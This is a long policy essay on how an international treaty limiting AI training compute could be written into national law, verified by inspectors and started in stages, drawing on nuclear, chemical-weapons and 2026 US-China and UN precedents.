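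An approved treaty may not be enough to get inspectors into a company's facilities, because they also need a national law that lets them in. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA on 12 June 1998. According to Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which covers foreign relations, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and in February 2008 President George W. Bush authorised officials to obtain the necessary warrants. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed. A compute limit delayed that long would be useless. Legislators should therefore debate the implementing bill together with the treaty, even though a dispute over one can then hold up both.

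### Rules that change after ratification

An AI treaty needs a compute threshold that members can update, but a legislature may not want to be bound by every later decision the members make. American courts have considered this problem in a dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned the pesticide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that its members agreed were critical. The members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for that year, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production, and said countries should take existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting all the existing stocks, and an environmental group sued.

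The group lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the treaty members' later decisions were political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating and American courts could not enforce as law. If those decisions were binding law, Congress might have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The court gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think the agreement had changed American law.

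Suppose an AI agency's board lowered the training limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Under the court's reasoning, an American company that then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would break no American law unless Congress had provided for the change. The United States could still be in breach of the treaty. The court's approach protects American voters from a rule that Congress never accepted, but it gives other countries less reason to trust an American promise.

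The Montreal Protocol also contains a solution. Its members can "adjust" the timetable for chemicals it already covers without a new ratification, whereas adding a chemical requires a formal amendment. Congress accepted later adjustments in advance by including them in its legal definition of the protocol. It was more cautious about methyl bromide, and told the EPA to be no stricter than the timetable in effect on 21 October 1998. An AI law could combine the two approaches by accepting new compute thresholds automatically within a fixed range and requiring a vote on any threshold outside it. A new kind of control, such as a limit on research, should always need ratification.

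Governments can also let each member opt out of a change to the rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) amended its International Health Regulations, the rules on disease outbreaks, in June 2024. As a European Union decision explains, such amendments bind every WHO member except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. Britain had ten months to review them and accepted them all, according to a government answer in the UK Parliament.

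The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by the US health department, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Marco Rubio said the amendments had lacked adequate public input and would have bound the country even after it left the WHO. They wanted Americans to decide health policy, "not unelected global actors".

The procedure let an elected government refuse the amendments without abandoning the older rules. But a country that does not object by the deadline is bound, so a government can accept a change without a vote in its parliament. National law could require a vote before the deadline. Opt-outs suit rules on incident reports and test methods, where one country's refusal does limited harm. They would not work for a training limit, because if the United States rejected a lower limit, China would have little reason to keep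 to it.

### Conditions on inspectors

American law on the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private factories under strict conditions. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It bars employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from taking part, which should reassure owners that the government will not use the inspection to look for unrelated offences. The president can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

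Two other conditions in the U.S. Code go further by barring inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States and letting the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The convention gives members no general right to refuse inspections, so a president who used this power could obey American law and still break the treaty. Other governments would then have an excuse to give themselves the same power.

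A close AI equivalent of the ban on sending samples abroad would be a rule that training records never leave the country. Such a rule is reasonable if inspectors can examine the records on site, on a computer that both sides trust.

The US Additional Protocol has a broader national security exclusion. The U.S. Code bars the government from declaring, or opening to the IAEA, any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Inspectors always have an official escort, and the president must give Congress 60 days' notice before adding sites to the declared list or removing them. Congress could accept such a wide exclusion with little downside because the United States is a recognised nuclear power and joined the protocol voluntarily, mainly to set an example.

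An AI agreement could not work on those terms. If both leading powers excluded every military site, each would suspect the other of moving forbidden training there. A narrower exclusion could keep secret what military computers are doing but let inspectors estimate their number, for instance from their electricity use. Armed forces may refuse even this, and their governments would then have to decide whether an agreement covering only civilian sites is worth having.

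Caution about secrets can also prevent inspection altogether. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. But they also describe an American agency escorting Russian inspectors around US nuclear weapons facilities. Governments can therefore admit even a rival's experts when they want the same access in return.

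### Courts, renewal and exit

A person or company harmed by an international decision needs a court that can review it. In 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the UN Security Council had listed him as a suspected supporter of terrorism. He could not see the evidence or contest it. The European Court of Justice struck down the freeze in 2008, even though the EU was only carrying out a UN decision. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

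An AI company accused of secret training should likewise be able to challenge a chip ban in a national court. A court in one country might then lift a penalty that other countries still apply. The treaty can reduce this risk by giving companies a fair hearing at the agency first, since judges have less reason to intervene when an independent reviewer has already examined the evidence.

Periodic renewal lets voters reconsider an agreement that an earlier generation made. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain new promises on disarmament, but they could not use the threat of expiry again. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, which ended in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier,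 so the fixed term did not keep inspections going until the treaty expired.

Renewal becomes risky if every member has to agree. Suppose 20 countries must each vote to renew an AI treaty, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 renew is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. It would be safer for the treaty to continue by default and for each parliament to vote every five years on whether to stay. Each government should have to publish an assessment of the agency before its parliament votes.

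A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It makes that judgement itself, as North Korea did in 2003. Such a clause gives voters a way out of a bad agreement, but it also lets a government prepare for a forbidden activity while still a member, then leave to carry it out. Under an AI treaty with the same notice period, a country could gather its chips legally, give notice, and finish a 100-day training run a little over six months later.

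The notice period for withdrawal should therefore be at least as long as the other members need to restart their own programmes, perhaps a year. Inspections should continue throughout, and chips that a country received as a benefit of membership should still be monitored after it leaves. If voters elected a government to withdraw, a longer notice period would delay the withdrawal but not prevent it.

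National law should also settle who can decide to leave the treaty. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could start Britain's withdrawal from the European Union. American presidents have left several treaties without a vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress can prevent this. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar clause would make an American promise on AI more credible and give legislators a say in leaving as well as joining.

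### How far democracies have gone in Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows how much nuclear authority democracies have been willing to share. Six countries founded it in 1957, and it now has the same 27 members as the EU. It legally owns the civilian enriched uranium and plutonium in its territory, although companies keep the right to use them. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can enter civilian nuclear sites. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the president must decide within three days.

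Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can also punish companies directly. It can withdraw their nuclear material or put them under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a fuel plant in Lingen, Germany, under outside management, and the plant then challenged the decision in the Court of Justice.

Euratom's members accept this because they share a court, a market and many other laws. Even so, they exclude material for military use. Voters also have less influence over Euratom than over most EU policy, since the European Parliament is usually only consulted on Euratom's laws. Members can leave, but doing so takes a lot of work. When Britain left in 2020, it had to set up its own safeguards inspectorate and make new agreements with the IAEA and several supplier countries.

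A group of democracies could copy the three-day court order and use it for AI inspections among themselves. China and the United States would not accept a common court with power over their companies, so a treaty that includes both has to rely on national courts and regulators.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and Congress has adapted its chemical weapons law to data centres. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the agency tells the American regulator that it wants to inspect a private data centre in Ohio with 30,000 registered chips. It names the inspectors and says it chose the site at random.

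The chemical weapons law requires officials to pass on notice of a routine inspection within six hours if they can, so the owner should have it in writing by three o'clock. Congress should add a duty to preserve training records from that moment, because an operator can delete them in minutes.

**Consent or warrant.** The owner refuses, and does not need a reason. On Tuesday the regulator asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The regulator has to show that the treaty is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the agency followed the agreed selection procedure. It also lists the areas and records the inspectors want to see. It does not have to show that the company did anything wrong. The judge issues the warrant on Wednesday.

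The standard would be higher if another country had accused the company of a violation and demanded a challenge inspection. The regulator would then need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and a satellite photograph of unusual cooling equipment might not be enough to get one. Treaty drafters should therefore require countries to register all large data centres, so that most inspections count as routine.

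**Managed access.** The chemical weapons law keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors with American escorts could choose 300 racks and read the serial numbers, but the company could withhold its training records as research data unless the treaty named them. Those records are the best evidence of what the company has trained.

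**Dispute.** The regulator says one locked room contains work for the Navy and invokes the national security exclusion. The inspectors ask for another way to answer their question, and both sides agree to measure the room's electricity use. The room draws 2 megawatts, enough for fewer than 2,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples. Over 100 days those chips could perform at most about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7 per cent of the limit. The inspectors can accept this result without learning what the Navy is doing. A tenfold gain in efficiency would make the same reading much less reassuring, because the room could then match a run of nearly 70 per cent of today's limit.

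If the two sides could not agree on a substitute, a panel of three technical experts could decide within five days whether the host's offer was good enough. The panel should not be able to compel access. It could only confirm that the inspectors' question remained unanswered, and the agency's board would then decide whether the United States had failed to cooperate. The board should treat a presidential refusal the same way.

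The company gets five days to mark trade secrets in the draft report, but it cannot change the conclusions. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary.

**Appeal.** The company can challenge the warrant, or the way officials carried it out, in an American court. It can ask the agency's own review panel to correct a finding about the site. If an inspector leaks a secret, immunity will probably prevent the company from suing the agency. The American chemical weapons law therefore lets companies seek damages from the US government for harm that inspectors cause. Other democracies should do the same, because companies will resist inspection less if they can be compensated for leaks.

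The warrant delayed the inspectors by about two days. Nobody could secretly move 30,000 chips in that time, but an operator could stop a forbidden job, so preserving the records matters more than getting inside on the first day.

### Whether a national regulator must come first

The inspection in Ohio depends on a national regulator that can deliver notices, obtain warrants and escort inspectors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal law, would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing centre. The most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Six weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal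 action* (2026) called national legislation "critical" for the international framework that OpenAI wants the United States to lead.

In a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that CAISI's tests would be close to advisory. If CAISI could test eight models a year and developers finished twelve, four could go on sale without a completed test, and the rule would weaken further as CAISI got busier. Khan suggests more funding or a limited extension of the deadline. She also questions OpenAI's plan for a new industry of private assessors, since the government could itself test the models of about five frontier developers.

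OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan's most useful warning is that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, California would lose its law and nothing effective would replace it. Definitions alone can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

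OpenAI's version of CAISI would also be a poor partner for an agency that limits training. It would test models before release, when the forbidden training might already be over, and it could not order a company to stop. The United States would have promised other countries limits that CAISI could not enforce. Anthropic proposed a stronger regulator eight days after OpenAI, according to Khan. Under its proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. This would give the government the power to stop a company, but the tests might still come after the forbidden training was over.

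Belfield describes a sequence that fits a training limit better. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission to start. The proposed international agency would build on these national systems.

International inspections therefore can't work until a national regulator exists, but governments can start negotiating before they finish building one. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to designate a national authority. An AI treaty could do the same and set a deadline for giving that authority the power to demand notice of large runs, enter data centres with a warrant and stop a forbidden run. A country without frontier developers might need only a small office to track its chips. The treaty should set minimum rules and leave stricter national laws in force. Otherwise, it could create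 the same gap between countries that Khan fears within the United States.

### Who should decide what

The international body should decide questions on which members need a common answer, and each member should decide through its national law how to apply that answer to companies and citizens.

| Subject | International body | National law |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Adjusts the number within an agreed range | Approves the range and any change beyond it |
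| Inspection | Chooses sites and reports what it finds | Sets the rules for warrants, escorts and secrets |
| Violations | Decides whether a member broke the limit | Stops the company and punishes it |
| Incidents | Warns other members | Makes companies report and can suspend their tests |
| Finished models | Maintains common test methods | Decides whether companies may sell them and who pays for harm |
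| Copyright, schools, jobs and political speech | Nothing | Everything |
| Membership | Suspends benefits after a violation | Decides whether to join, stay or leave |

Neither should let companies or AI systems decide how much danger the public must accept, or when a rival's violation justifies abandoning restraint.

AI systems will probably do much of the monitoring, since no inspectorate could read every training record. They can flag suspicious jobs, and a national regulator might let them pause a job for a few hours. An official should then have to confirm or lift the pause the same day, and the company should be able to object before a judge.

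## Getting it started: who joins first and in what order

An AI treaty with inspectors cannot work without the United States and China. It also needs the countries that make advanced chips and, later, every country with large data centres. Governments are unlikely to accept inspections, limits and penalties all at once. The United States proposed such a package for nuclear technology in 1946. The proposal failed, and governments then spent half a century building today's system in stages.

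### The nuclear timetable

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect all the others. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishing a violator. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the system was working.

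Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their nuclear weapons first and then discuss controls. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each proposal required the other side to take the bigger risk first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason if it froze China's developers behind their American rivals, or if it required American developers to stop before anyone had counted China's chips.

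Smaller steps reduce this risk. Suppose a government would lose 8 points by opening its whole AI programme if its rival gave nothing in return. If the two open up in eight equal steps, and each waits for the other before going further, neither risks more than 1 point at a time. A government that cheats on the last step has no later step to lose, so by then the agreement needs lasting benefits or penalties.

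Nuclear inspection developed in this piecemeal way, as the table shows.

| Year | Step | What inspectors could do | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | Nothing, because governments never adopted it | |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | Check projects that the agency assisted | An offer of help with nuclear energy |
| 1961 | First safeguards rules | Check small reactors | Growing trade in reactors |
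| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | Nothing new until members signed safeguards agreements | French and Chinese bomb tests, and a shared American and Soviet interest |
| 1972 | First full safeguards agreement under the treaty, with Finland | Check all of a country's declared material | The treaty's deadlines |
| 1988 | American and Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles in force | Visit the other power's missile sites | Mikhail Gorbachev's acceptance of foreign inspectors |
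| 1997 | Additional Protocol approved | Look for undeclared activities | Iraq's secret programme |

Inspectors could first check all of one country's declared material 26 years after Baruch's speech. Governments took another 25 years to approve a standard agreement for finding what a country had not declared. Most of the delay was political. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, about 50 governments drafted the standard safeguards agreement in under a year.

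The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to satisfy West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets, so the draft confined routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. The United States and Britain had already offered in December 1967 to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA, which the treaty did not require. Foreign competitors could then no longer complain that only their own plants would be inspected. An early American offer to open one frontier data centre to inspectors could help an AI treaty in the same way.

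Alarming events helped but were not enough to produce an agreement. Baruch presented his plan only ten months after Hiroshima, and it still failed. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany in the Soviet case, and they could agree on that without limiting themselves. The two leading AI powers might similarly agree to keep the most dangerous models from criminals long before they agreed to slow their own developers.

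The United States and the Soviet Union did not regularly inspect each other's missile sites until 1988, more than 40 years after the Baruch Plan. An AI agreement would need American and Chinese inspections close to the beginning. The nuclear case also shows the harm in waiting, since the world's stockpile grew from fewer than a dozen weapons in 1946 to more than 35,000 by 1970.

### Four places to start

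The table compares four possible starting points for an AI agreement.

| Who starts | Main advantage | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Two governments can open over four fifths of the computing power to inspection | Their relations worsen and one of them walks out |
| A club of allies | Members trust each other more and make most of the equipment for advanced chips | China keeps racing outside it |
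| A universal UN body | Every country has a say | It cannot agree on anything that restrains the leading powers |
| National AI institutes | Their staff already test models | They remain advisers with no power over developers |

Governments have tried all four, but their progress is easy to overstate. Talks create no obligations. Sharing information is a commitment if members have agreed what to report and when. Binding powers let a body set limits, send inspectors or impose penalties. By early December 2026, governments had held many talks and promised to share some information, but had given no international body the power to inspect a data centre or stop a developer.

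### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing two years later to start new ones. Former officials told Chow that Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but also a reason for Chinese officials to say little.

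The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and another session in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

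Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) carried an agenda for the November session between the US and China from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to the account, the two sides needed to define a major risk, choose which incidents to report and how quickly, and decide what would happen if either failed to report. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

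It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's wish to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions the session. On 24 November, the magazine Caixin still described it as planned for that month. The description appeared beside Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model.

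The difference between the two accounts of Shenzhen matters because a promise about military AI is hard to enforce if the two sides have not published the same wording. An incident channel would be easier to judge, since it is clear whether officials have answered an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Even a working line is useless if officials refuse to answer it. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

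The dialogue also depends on trade relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The governments should put the incident channel in a separate agreement, so that neither can close it to gain an advantage in a tariff dispute.

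Argentina and Brazil show that two rivals can move from talks to inspections. Both had secret nuclear programs, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents agreed to cooperate in 1985 and soon visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency in which Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. The agreement they signed with the IAEA that December took effect in 1994. This is an encouraging precedent for an agreement between the US and China, but Argentina and Brazil were an easier case because neither had a bomb and their new civilian governments wanted better relations.

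An agreement can start with two countries and bring in others later. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then obtained stronger promises on disarmament and peaceful technology, and the treaty opened for signature the following July. They could bargain because the treaty depended on their signatures. Countries that make chips or host large data centres would have similar influence over an AI treaty, but most others would not.

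### A club of allies

A club's strength depends mainly on whether the United States joins, because the club would then have most of the world's AI computing power. All countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth. A club that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also withhold chips and chip-making machines from countries that refused inspection.

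Nuclear suppliers formed a club of this kind after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Seven countries met in London from 1975 and published common export rules in 1978, without waiting for a universal treaty. But the seven included the Soviet Union, so a buyer could not simply turn to the rival bloc. An AI club without China would have a large gap from the start, and China is already building its own supply of chips.

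The club that OpenAI and other companies proposed to the G7 in June 2026 has made little visible progress. Three months later OpenAI was still asking the United States to take the lead. China is not in the G7, and the United States had just cut off the other members' access to two American models. Those members might reasonably ask for a guarantee of notice and continued service before they accept American leadership.

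Other coalitions have gone further in their statements. Norway and Finland's September call for binding measures on frontier AI began with over 20 countries, most of them European. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A summit hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron issued a separate call, which 17 states and ten AI developers backed.

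These signatures show that many governments would support an agreement, but they do not bind the developers, nearly all of which are in the United States and China. The European signatories could make their support more effective with a concrete commitment, such as opening their own large data centres to inspection first or refusing market access to models from uninspected developers.

China has started a broader organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The United States has rejected it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect or penalise anyone.

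WAICO could spread useful technology and train officials in countries that American proposals have mostly treated as customers. But it could become an obstacle if two organisations, one led from Washington and one from Shanghai, wrote incompatible rules for the same developers. Even if they agree on nothing else, the simplest safeguard is for both to define "incident" and "large training run" the same way.

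### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership and the slowest procedures. All 193 members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, who says that governments cannot review the two bodies and perhaps strengthen them until 2027 or 2028.

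Oweke also criticised AI companies for demanding international action while largely failing to take part in the UN's discussions. Altman and Amodei did address the Security Council in September. The Council is the only one of these bodies that can already bind every country. But a briefing creates no obligations, and the United States or China can veto any resolution that would create them.

Guterres set a more modest aim in November when he asked members for a risk management framework within a year. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November to discuss it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including an American diplomat and Chinese experts.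 They excluded military AI from the agenda and planned for pledges instead of a negotiated agreement.

Members could meet the one-year goal if the framework stays voluntary, but the largest developers could then ignore it. The independent oversight that Guterres wants for it would need a separate decision. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to finish the work.

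The framework could do the most good in poorer countries. Gill said high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A warning about a dangerous AI agent is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, also told Stokel-Walker that the UN should focus on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

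China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the UN has no binding powers. Letting UN experts visit a Chinese data centre would be better evidence of its sincerity. The United States opposes such oversight as a threat to its sovereignty. The General Assembly could still create an agency by majority vote, but the inspectors would then have hardly any frontier developers to inspect.

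### A network of national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco, and its members have since run joint tests. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Belfield wants the network to grow into an international agency.

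Bank regulation developed roughly this way. Central banks from the main Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank failed and caused losses abroad. The committee has no legal power, but its members put its standards into national law, and many other countries copied them. The committee took until 1988 to reach its first agreement on how much capital banks must hold.

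A network of AI institutes could start more quickly because the institutes already share methods, but they would need legal powers before the network could restrain anyone. The American institute, for example, still cannot block a model's release. Governments can also change an institute's priorities or stop it from sharing what it learns. The network is therefore a good place to develop tests and train future inspectors, but not to decide whether a country has cheated. It could invite Chinese testers to work on a harmless model first, so that both sides could compare methods without exposing anything valuable.

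### What the current efforts have decided

| Effort | What it can do | Who or what is missing | Decisions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China dialogue | Hold talks; share information if the channel works | All other countries | To create a channel and keep talking |
| G7 discussion of a US-led forum | Hold talks | China | No forum yet |
| Norway and Finland's call | Put political pressure on others | About 160 UN members | A joint demand for binding measures |
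| WAICO | Organise cooperation among members | The United States | A founding agreement |
| UN scientific panel | Share information about evidence and risks | A right to developers' secret records | Reports, but no rules |
| Geneva Global Dialogue | Hold talks | About 30 UN members sent no delegation | No binding rules |
| Security Council session | Bind all countries, but only by a resolution | Everyone except the 15 members has no vote | No binding limits on AI |
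| Bridgetown summit | Hold talks and collect pledges | Military AI | No negotiated agreement planned |

The channel between the US and China is the most useful of these for restraint, because it could give each government facts it lacks about the other. The UN panel and the national institutes can help everyone understand those facts. None of these needs to wait for the others, but only the two leading powers can start limiting most frontier training.

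### A plan in four stages

A reasonable plan would begin with warnings, then move to counting chips, limiting training and widening the membership. Each stage would have a test, so governments could see whether earlier promises had worked before committing to more.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn: six months | The United States and China | Define serious incidents and staff a channel day and night | Each answers ten surprise drills in a row within an hour, and no serious incident emerges that a side knew about and hid |
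| Count: the next year | The main chip-making countries join | Register new chips, list large data centres and try out monitoring equipment | Too few new chips are missing for a forbidden training run, and experts cannot defeat the equipment unnoticed |
| Limit: the next 18 months | Other countries with large data centres join | Ratify a treaty, admit inspectors and accept penalties | Inspectors have visited every registered training site, and every member's regulator can stop a run |
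| Widen | Any country can join | Give new members computing time, warnings and help with inspections | Parliaments review membership every five years |

Ten drills are enough to expose a badly run channel. Officials who meet the deadline only 80 per cent of the time have about an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten (0.8^10). Drills cannot show whether a government will report an embarrassing incident, so the first test also covers incidents that a government hides. That test would catch only the incidents that became known, but a government could not be sure which ones would.

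The second test covers only new chips because about a million older ones may never be registered. If the test included them, the plan would fail immediately. Members should estimate how much training the unregistered chips could do and lower their confidence in the agreement accordingly. The risk will shrink as those chips wear out, though better training methods will make each of them more useful in the meantime.

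The separate agreement with Taiwan would have to be ready by the second stage. Other countries should be able to comment on the rules before the third stage. Otherwise the United States and China could agree on a limit that suits them both, such as one just above their own next models, and present it to everyone else as final.

National legislatures should start work during the first stage. If they wait for a signed treaty, they might then take years to pass the laws that inspectors depend on, as the United States did with its Additional Protocol. A failed test should not cancel the earlier stages. If the two powers cannot agree on a chip register, for example, they still benefit from a working incident channel.

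### Whether AI moves too fast for this

The plan takes three years to reach the end of its third stage, and AI may advance too quickly for that. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 29,000 chips for 100 days today will need only 29 chips for the same period after three years. If they become three times as efficient each year, it will need about 1,100. Inspectors could not reliably find either number of chips at a hidden site. Amodei fears that AI agents could take over much of the internet even sooner, within six to twelve months, when the chip register would not yet exist.

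People who make this argument usually conclude that governments should either act at once or give up on inspection. The Baruch Plan shows the danger of demanding everything at once, but following the slow nuclear timetable isn't safe either. A few agreements have been reached much faster. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They saved time by leaving out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspections on each other's territory. Both superpowers then kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

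Governments can therefore agree quickly on limits that they can check from outside, but such limits leave a loophole. For AI, the United States and China could agree in advance to pause training temporarily at their largest sites after a serious incident. Satellites could partly verify the pause by measuring heat from the cooling equipment. Smaller sites could go on training, so the pause would give governments time but could not replace inspection.

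In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing without inspectors to verify the halt. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A similar halt for AI would be very valuable if governments used it to build the register and the monitoring equipment, but treating it as a solution would be dangerous because a developer could use the time to prepare a much larger training run.

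Some of the stages can also overlap. Engineers can test monitoring equipment while diplomats are still defining what counts as an incident, and lawyers can draft the treaty before anyone has agreed to sign it. The second stage should begin on a fixed date unless one side publishes its reasons for refusing. These changes might shorten the plan from three years to about 18 months, although no government has moved that fast on inspections of its most valuable technology.

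If a dangerous capability arrives before then, governments will have to rely on national regulators, the incident channel and whatever halt they can negotiate. They could prepare by publishing a complete draft treaty. If legislatures had already debated the draft, governments could decide whether to sign within weeks of a serious AI incident, whereas the Additional Protocol took six years.
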